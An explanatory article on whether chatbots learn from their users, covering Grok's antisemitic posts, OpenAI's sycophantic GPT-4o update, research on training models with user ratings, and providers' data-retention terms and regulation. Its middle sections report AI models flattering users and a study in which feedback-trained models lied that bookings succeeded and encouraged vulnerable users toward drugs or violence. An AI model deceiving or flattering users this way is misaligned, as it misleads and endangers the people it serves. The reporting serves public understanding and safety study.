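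Jacobin's explanation was that Grok "can learn from all the data on X", as Tay had learned from its users, although it blamed Grok's design more than the people who talked to it. The Forward later gave two causes, new instructions from xAI and, citing Musk, Grok "absorbing and regurgitating" too much of what people posted. But in his post of 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to please and be manipulated". This describes a chatbot that goes along with its current user, which it can do without retaining anything.

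xAI's first statement had made learning sound more likely. "Thanks to the millions of users on X," the company wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), it could "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". Users report the problems in this account, and xAI does the updating. A quick reader could easily take it to mean that the users' posts update Grok.

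A few days later xAI published a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added old instructions to Grok's prompts. xAI (2025) listed all of them and reported that its engineers had run experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations, which remove parts to see what changes. These lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

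The product assembles Grok's context afresh for each reply from its instructions and the posts in the thread. If a neo-Nazi had posted in the thread, the second instruction amounted to a request to match the neo-Nazi's tone. xAI wrote that the lines had caused Grok to reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech, "in the same X thread". Users therefore influenced Grok's replies through its context. In an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the incident had involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning".

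xAI had an obvious interest in calling the episode "a bug, plain and simple", as Lim did, and parts of its account are open to doubt. NPR linked the posts to another instruction, which xAI had added over the previous weekend and removed on the Tuesday, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Axios noted that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council had found Grok using the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time" hundreds of times, and thought the behaviour was not new. If so, an update from the night before cannot explain all of it. Outsiders also had little chance to check. Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, so anyone who compared Grok before and after the repair would have been comparing two models.

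These doubts suggest that other instructions contributed, or that the problem lay in what xAI had trained Grok on, but they don't make live updating more likely. In July, a group of House members asked xAI why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's "training data and model weights". Lim's letter does not really answer this, because an instruction to be blunt cannot by itself supply a stereotype about Jewish surnames. Grok must have learned the stereotype in training or taken it from the thread.

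Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. In June 2025 Musk had also asked users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for use in training. Replies included the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. So Grok does learn from people on X, if "learn" means that their posts are used in later training. But a post from Monday night could not have reached the weights through training in time for Grok's replies on Tuesday morning unless xAI had retrained and released the model overnight, which Lim's letter rules out.

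A joke can still spread through Grok within a day. Suppose one user gets Grok to call itself MechaHitler. Others quote the reply and tag Grok, and the thread it receives includes the quotation. Grok uses the name again, and more people quote it. The name is stored in public posts on X, which can be read or deleted, though from outside this looks just like a chatbot learning a name.

### Who is to blame, and what rules follow

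The explanations of Grok's posts differ in whom they hold responsible. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Washington Post (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, 2025) that the bigger question might be whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. He thought it less interesting if users can trick a chatbot into saying terrible things. Companies have reason to prefer the explanation that blames users. Microsoft attributed Tay's posts to a coordinated attack, and Musk's first explanation was that people had manipulated Grok. Bender made a related point about the Bengali story, telling BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious abilities makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift accountability onto "the so-called AI systems themselves".

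American legislators mostly held the company responsible. In July 2025 sixteen senators wrote to xAI about its "failure to take reasonable measures" against hate speech (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X*, 2025). Their complaint makes sense whether the fault was in Grok's instructions, its training or users' posts.

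Although these stories are familiar, very few op-eds or hearing statements, if any, seem to call for a rule on the grounds that chatbots learn from every user as they talk. Murphy's 2023 post came close to this premise but proposed no rule. Some statutes mention learning in their definitions of AI, but that is a matter of drafting, not an argument for a rule.

A House hearing on chatbots on 18 November 2025 shows people arguing instead from concerns that don't depend on whether a chatbot learns. Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, called for "greater levels of transparency and accountability" when companies use AI for important decisions, and promoted the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill covering housing, employment and education. She also warned of users who become dependent on chatbots, develop delusions or take their own lives (Clarke, 2025, *Opening Statement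 as Prepared for Delivery*).

Two witnesses did base arguments on chatbots' learning, by which they meant later training. John Torous told the subcommittee that if companies use Americans' mental health data "to train AI, people should give explicit informed consent", and not through a checkbox buried in the terms, Scripps News reported. His proposal applies only where a company does train on the data, so it doesn't depend on how many do.

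Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, came closest to saying that chatbots learn from everyone. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) told the subcommittee that six leading American developers, by default, "opt their users into having their chatbot data used for model retraining". King also listed exceptions, including business versions, whose chats the developers exclude from retraining. King saw the danger as memorisation, which researchers had so far demonstrated with text from the web, and expected it to become more serious as companies trained on more conversations.

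King proposed that Congress stop developers from opting users in to training by default and require them to remove personal information from chats before training on them. King also proposed that developers remove whole conversations about sensitive subjects, such as health, by default. These rules assume that developers train on chats, since otherwise there would be little point in cleaning them. But the rules would be largely unworkable if chatbots learned live, because a developer can remove a diagnosis from a conversation only if some time passes between the user typing it and the start of training.

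## How user ratings changed GPT-4o in April 2025

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter people after OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days. The company said that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause.

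So people who used ChatGPT did change it for everyone, but they did so through later training. Nearly all of the many steps in that training happen after the user has closed the chat.

### From a chat to a new model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described parts of this process. Outsiders have to infer the rest, mostly from research papers.

The company first needs permission to train on a conversation. On consumer accounts, this depends on its terms and the user's settings, but a rating can override the settings. If someone who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists ratings as a separate route into training.

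Next, the company picks conversations. Human reviewers read "a subset of chats" with Gemini, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. An early public example is InstructGPT, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took prompts from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team dropped prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and kept at most 200 from any one customer. OpenAI doesn't explain in its help articles how it picks ChatGPT conversations now, but it probably takes a sample, since it has hundreds of millions of users.

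Companies then try to remove personal details, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the prompts for InstructGPT. Anthropic separates each chat from the user's ID and runs tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", while OpenAI says more vaguely that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. Separating a chat from an account doesn't change what the user typed. A memo about Project Heron would still contain that name, and a filter that looks for phone numbers and home addresses would probably miss a product name.

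Companies also discard text they don't want a model to learn from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content and spam among the material the company filters out of web text. It also describes removing duplicates, because a model is more likely to repeat text that appears many times in its training data. OpenAI may well screen chats in the same way, but that is an inference. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used real ratings, reports that users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when it should refuse. The researchers tried filtering out examples that discouraged refusals, but this helped only slightly, and they kept most of those examples.

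The conversations that remain can become training material in two ways. A person can write a better answer for the model to imitate, as Google's reviewers do when they suggest improvements. Or the company can turn people's judgements into a reward signal, usually by training a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. Ouyang and colleagues used both methods for InstructGPT. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. The model was also trained on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Customers supplied many of the prompts and contractors supplied the judgements, whereas a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gets the judgements from its users too.

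OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the GPT-4o episode, describes the remaining steps. During training, the model writes several new answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers that users originally saw are not used in this step. At Meta, one round of this training took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

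OpenAI then tests the candidate model with safety checks and offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Its own experts also chat with the model. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. If the results look good, it releases the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, whereas some other products retrain within hours.

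### What the tests missed

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding the ratings was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. The new model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

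The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

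The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. OpenAI's measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to score well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which changed the model's context but not its weights. On Monday 28 April it began replacing these with the weights of the previous version, which it had kept, and this took about 24 hours. A user who gave a fawning answer a thumbs-down that Saturday may have helped persuade OpenAI's staff to withdraw the model, but the rating did not change the weights that produced the next answer.

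It isn't certain that the ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. It gave no weights for its reward signals, and no comparison of the update with and without the ratings. Its two post-mortems also seem to differ on whether training on ratings was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents it as an established practice and says the mistake was to focus "too much on short-term feedback". In the second, the April update introduced the signal from ratings. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, but it didn't say whether it had.

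OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made ChatGPT's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. A user who felt that ChatGPT had learned to flatter them in particular could therefore have been partly right.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality or reliability problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early trial phase for new models and promised to announce even subtle updates. It said it would revise how it used ratings to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on them.

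### How a new signal can outvote an old one

The simplest way to combine several reward signals is a weighted sum. If $r_i(x, y)$ is the score that signal $i$ gives to answer $y$ in context $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that signal, the total reward is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x, y).$$

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but it does write that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape how the model behaves after training.

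Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a cousin's restaurant, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Primary signal | Predicted user rating | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering answer scores higher overall once user ratings have 40% of the weight, even though the gap between the answers on the primary signal hasn't changed. With these scores, the order flips when user ratings have more than two-sevenths of the weight (about 29%). Adding a reasonable-looking signal and giving it slightly too much weight is enough to make a model flatter people, even if nobody decided that it should.

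Meta ran the comparison that is missing from OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues worked with the heart, or "Love", reactions that people can leave on messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot model in the same way, except for the weight on hearts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each signal scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the signals competed over the model's weights and not, as in the table, over a single answer.)

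The researchers tested all three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that gave no weight to hearts, and the version that gave them the most weight received 28% more. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the middle version and 16% in the version that gave hearts the most weight.

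The most heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. No user had asked for this, and no single heart could have caused it. The change came from a pattern across about 100,000 hearts, and it affected people who had never left one.

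Meta's experiment varied only the weight on hearts, so it is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that users' reactions can change a chatbot's general manner. It also makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, though it can't show how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from the ratings.

### An early result with simulated users

Researchers had anticipated problems with training on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models simulated the users and generated the ratings. The conversations covered four areas: therapy, booking a trip, advice on a risky choice, and politics. These were split into 28 narrower settings, with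 128,000 starting prompts in all.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because those simulated users rewarded encouragement.

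Real users may not all reward such answers, so the researchers ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users open to this kind of manipulation. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of the users in its context. Training had put a rule about a type of person into the weights, so the model would have treated a new user with a similar description the same way.

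The usual safeguards did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, which may help explain how GPT-4o passed OpenAI's offline evaluations six months later.

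All the users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated ratings do not represent real ones in every setting, and that the setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users giving such ratings would be enough. They may be right, but OpenAI reported only that GPT-4o had become too agreeable in general, not that it had singled out particular users.

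### Whether user feedback is worth training on

Companies use ratings despite the damage they can do, partly because they are cheap and come from the product's users, whose tastes may differ from those of paid contractors. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from ratings. Much of the recent work looks beyond thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to what users type next, such as "that's wrong" or "could you label the y-axis?"

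Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such comments in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. Comments on the previous answer were common, making up more than half of users' later messages, but praise was rare and often came for the wrong reasons. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found people thanking the chatbot for answering requests that it should have refused. A company that simply rewarded whatever users praised would be training its model to do more of this. (The program that sorted the messages was right only about half the time on full conversations, so the averages are rough.)

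The team then had a stronger model rewrite answers in response to users' complaints about them, and trained on the rewritten answers. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Later results are more encouraging. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained four models on 14,000 exchanges from WildChat, each consisting of the conversation so far, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Without ratings or labels, the models got better at following instructions and did no worse on other tests. They also improved when trained on a random, uncurated sample of conversations, but lost a little ability in mathematics and coding, which suggests that selecting the conversations matters.

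*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that earlier studies underrated feedback because they used AI judges to measure its value. The researchers took 1,000 real complaints and asked models to revise the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when the large model fixed the problem only after seeing the complaint, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time.

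This is good evidence that complaints contain information that models lack. It doesn't show that training on complaints works, because the study put each complaint in the models' context and didn't change their weights. Another AI judge decided whether a problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also excluded praise at the start, so their results don't conflict with the finding that praise is a poor guide.

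Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded many complaints that applied only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, the complaint is useful for that person, but a company that trained on it might end up giving vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers had a model check which complaints should apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed. The rest belong, if anywhere, in the product's memory of the individual user.

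### A million ratings and one secret

Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought ChatGPT used their input only to judge its answers. That describes rather well what OpenAI did with ratings in April 2025. The interviewees might not have guessed that the effect would arrive all at once, in a release, and would reach people with quite different tastes.

The same episode, though, is not evidence that a chatbot can pick up a fact from one user and pass it on to another. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many ratings it used, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so it could easily have collected millions. Many of those people like to hear that their idea is brilliant, so their ratings push the model's weights in the same direction and the effects add up. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a memo about Project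 Heron, the rating may make the model slightly more likely to write crisp memos in general. But hardly anyone else is rating answers about Project Heron, so no such effect builds up to teach the model the name.

Ratings can affect more than tone if enough of them favour the same content. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that hundreds of deliberately rated answers changed which factual claims small models chose in multiple-choice tests, though it took thousands to change what the models wrote about such claims in their own words. This finding gives companies a reason to worry about organised campaigns, but it gives an employee no reason to worry that one chat has taught ChatGPT the name of a product.

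A better reason for the employee to hesitate before pressing thumbs-up on the memo is that doing so may let the developer train on the whole conversation, including the mention of Project Heron, even if the employee had opted out. The rating itself reveals almost nothing.

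## Who decides whether a conversation is used for training

An employee who types "Project Heron" into a chatbot can't tell from the conversation whether the provider may train on it. That depends on the type of account, its settings, and sometimes a contract the employer signed. Providers write most of these rules themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in 2025.

### Anthropic's pop-up

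Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only with their permission. Rating an answer was one way to give permission, and a dialog box told users this when they rated one, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024).

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) announced a different arrangement. The company would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would answer while signing up. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after a deadline they would have to answer it to keep using Claude. Anthropic first set the deadline for 28 September, then moved it to 8 October.

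Anthropic described its new policy on training with user chats as "giving users the choice". According to *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without turning the switch off gave permission. The law firm Goldfarb's note to clients, *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), therefore treated the change as training by default with an opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic asked every user but preselected consent.

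The answer also affected how long Anthropic stores chats. If the user gives permission, Anthropic may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, separated from the user's identity. Otherwise, the older 30-day period applies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the 30 days as the time it takes to clear a chat from its storage after the user deletes it, so an undeleted chat can presumably stay in the user's history for much longer.

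If a user turns off the training setting, Anthropic excludes both their earlier and new chats from future training. But it doesn't remove earlier chats from a training run that has already started or from a model that has already been trained.

The new terms mostly protected old conversations because they covered only new or "resumed" chats. However, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* includes "the entire related conversation" in what the company may train on. An employee who reopened a year-old chat about Project Heron to ask one more question may have made the whole chat available for training.

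Anthropic exempted Claude for Work, Claude's government and education versions, and its API from the consumer terms, including when customers use the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The exemption depends on the account, so the consumer terms cover a programmer who uses Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, through a personal Pro plan, even if the code belongs to an employer whose Claude account is exempt.

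### Six developers and 28 documents

With this change, Anthropic joined the other five companies in the study behind Jennifer King's testimony to Congress. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the terms for the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies they encountered while signing up and using it. In total, they gathered 28 documents.

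The researchers sorted the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They did not use language models for this because they didn't trust the models to be accurate.

The evidence is uneven for King's statement to Congress that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep and review users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". They included Anthropic only because of its August announcement, which came after the main collection of documents. The companies also often wrote that they "may" train on something, and King and colleagues assumed that a company does so unless it expressly rules it out. That assumption is sensible for a user deciding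 what to type, but it doesn't establish what any company did.

Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats. Google did so only if the teenager opted in. The researchers inferred it for the other three because they allowed teenage users and didn't mention treating their chats differently. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept customers under 18.

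The study is most convincing about how hard the terms are to find. In nearly every case, the researchers found practices in secondary pages that were missing from the company's main privacy policy. They had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. Even then, a company's position could be unclear. King and colleagues include Google in their text among the companies without a clear way to opt out, but their table lists it as offering one.

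The researchers also objected that exempting business customers creates a two-tiered system, because most people never change a default, especially when changing it has no visible effect. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", wording the researchers thought was meant to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

### The terms in late 2026

The companies have revised their terms since the study. The table compares four of them as they stood in late 2026.

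| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | How long it keeps chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | A rating can release the whole conversation; law or security can require longer storage |
| Google | Trains while "Keep activity" is on | Separate terms for work accounts, which exclude training without permission | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Feedback can release the last 24 hours of chats; reviewed chats stay for up to three years |
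| Meta | Trains; users in the EU can object | May use messages sent to businesses that reply with its AI | No fixed period | Does not train on content that users have deleted |
| Anthropic | Trains if the setting is on | No training without permission | Up to five years with permission; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Keeps rated chats for up to five years and flagged chats for up to two |

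The exceptions can apply to people who thought they had opted out of training. Of the three companies that may train on feedback regardless of the user's setting, Google has the broadest rule. Someone who has turned off "Keep activity" and then complains about one answer also sends Google their chats from the last 24 hours, including any files in them.

An employee can release a company's data in the same way. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the version for its commercial products, states that the company doesn't train on business chats by default but may do so when someone reports a bug or presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The owner of a business account can remove these buttons for everyone, which seems wise for a firm that bought the account to keep its chats out of training.

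Safety checks are another exception. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat, the company may train on it even if the user refused permission, but only to build its safety team's models for detecting misuse. It keeps the scores from these checks for up to seven years. Google's human reviewers may also read chats for safety reasons when "Keep activity" is off. In both cases, the user's refusal still prevents the chat from being used to train the main chatbot.

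Users who refuse training by turning off "Keep activity" also can't connect Gemini to their documents and email in Google Workspace. With the setting off, Google can still turn chats into anonymised data and use that to improve its services. In November 2025 PolitiFact suggested that people who didn't want Google to train on their conversations could use temporary chats or stay signed out. In its current notice, Google rules out training on temporary chats but only refers signed-out users to its general privacy policy.

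Meta gives users the least control. In 2024 it offered no way to opt out of training except in Brazil and Europe, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), although it promised not to train in future on anything a user had deleted. Europeans can object by filling in a form. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta also promises not to train on private messages between friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI. One member of a chat can therefore make another member's messages available for training. In March 2026, almost a year after the original announcement, Meta added an explanation that it may train on messages shared this way.

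Companies can also use stored chats for purposes other than training. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Meta changed Facebook's privacy policy in December 2025 so that it could use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails and then sees advertisements for boots might well conclude that the chatbot has learned about them, but Meta could have used a stored record of the chat to choose the advertisements without changing the chatbot.

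### Chats that OpenAI had to keep

A 2025 court order required OpenAI to keep millions of people's ChatGPT logs as possible evidence in a lawsuit, not for training. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for its articles. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

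The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most programmers using OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. An employee who mentioned Project Heron in a temporary chat that June would have been wrong to expect OpenAI to delete it within a month, though still right that OpenAI would not train on it.

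OpenAI wrote that it stored the preserved chats in a separate system, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it could use them only to meet its legal obligations. Users' training settings did not change. So the order made the logging claim true for chats that OpenAI would otherwise have erased, but it did not affect live updating or later training.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts connected with dozens of websites that the newspapers had named. The lawsuit was still ongoing in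 October 2026.

In November 2025, Judge Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million older chats with identifying details removed. Strangers can therefore read a conversation even if no model was trained on it.

Some people online suspected that OpenAI secretly welcomed the order because it wanted to keep everything. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called such arguments bad faith. He thought OpenAI's resistance was evidence against the common belief that it trains on all user data despite its promises. That evidence is weak, because OpenAI had other reasons to resist, including the risk of losing paying customers to a competitor, and a company could object to storing deleted chats while misusing the ones it already had.

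Another example is from June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, including for many customers who had a zero-retention agreement. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, are visible only across many requests. A system that checks each request and then deletes it would miss the pattern. Anthropic later wrote that the policy was "not motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data".

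### What governments have required

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, became the first regulator to interrupt ChatGPT over its use of personal data. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It also objected to inaccurate answers and the lack of an age check. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training.

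Most of this concerned later training, and the form gave people some control over it. The Garante also mentioned a recent fault, unrelated to training, that had exposed some users' data to others. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT collects data for training and how people can object. The order in effect required OpenAI to correct its customers' folk theories at its own expense. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

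The US Federal Trade Commission addressed a narrower problem in February 2024, when it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using customers' existing data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. Anthropic's change a year and a half later seems to have been neither quiet nor retroactive, since users saw a pop-up and the new terms did not cover dormant chats. Whether the training switch should have been on by default is a separate question.

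The warning was guidance and created no new rule, but the Commission does have enforcement powers. According to King and colleagues, it had made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms built from it, though none of the three was a large chatbot developer.

As a customer, the US government can set conditions on training in its contracts. Under the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, federal agencies must permanently bar their suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. The bar covers the AI's answers as well as what officials type, but an agency could still have a supplier train a model for the agency's own use. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a standard contract clause that would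 also stop suppliers from using government data to train or improve their models. A supplier could obey a ban on training and still keep logs, so an agency worried about a break-in needs separate terms on storage and deletion.

In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed similar protection for everyone. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work, including to train AI, without their express prior consent. The act would replace an opt-out with an opt-in, as King urged at the House hearing. King and colleagues add that no company should include children by default.

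Existing law gives children some protection. In 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission revised its rules on the data of children under 13, it stated that a company needs a parent's separate consent before it passes a child's information to another company to train AI. The separate consent requirement doesn't apply to a chatbot company that trains its own models on what children tell it. Many of the bills about children and chatbots don't cover the use of conversations for training. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would keep minors away from AI companions. It addresses none of the five claims, because it doesn't govern what happens to a conversation afterwards.

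### Whether anyone can check

A sceptic may object that these settings and contracts are only promises. Nobody outside a company can watch it assemble a training set. King and colleagues read what the companies had published but couldn't inspect the companies' practices.

Users can't easily check whether a company has kept a promise not to train on their chats. Someone could opt out, mention an invented name to the chatbot and ask the next version about it. If the answer shows no trace of the chat, the company may have excluded the chat from training, or it may have trained on it without the model memorising the name. King and colleagues note that isolating the effect of one piece of training data is practically impossible.

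California law might force companies to disclose more. From 2026, it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but King and colleagues expected little from this because the summaries can be very general and the law is hard to enforce. Meta has published this kind of information, and confirms that it trains on people's interactions with its AI. It says that "there isn't just one window of time" in which it collected the data and that it adds new data on a "rolling, ongoing basis", which tells a user almost nothing about a particular chat.

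Outsiders sometimes learn how companies handle users' chats. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw information identifying the users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. A lawsuit can also force a company to produce its records, as happened to OpenAI. A company that secretly broke its training promises would have to keep its employees quiet and its documents out of court. This makes wholesale deception risky, but it does little to prevent mistakes or to stop companies from reading vague terms in their own favor.

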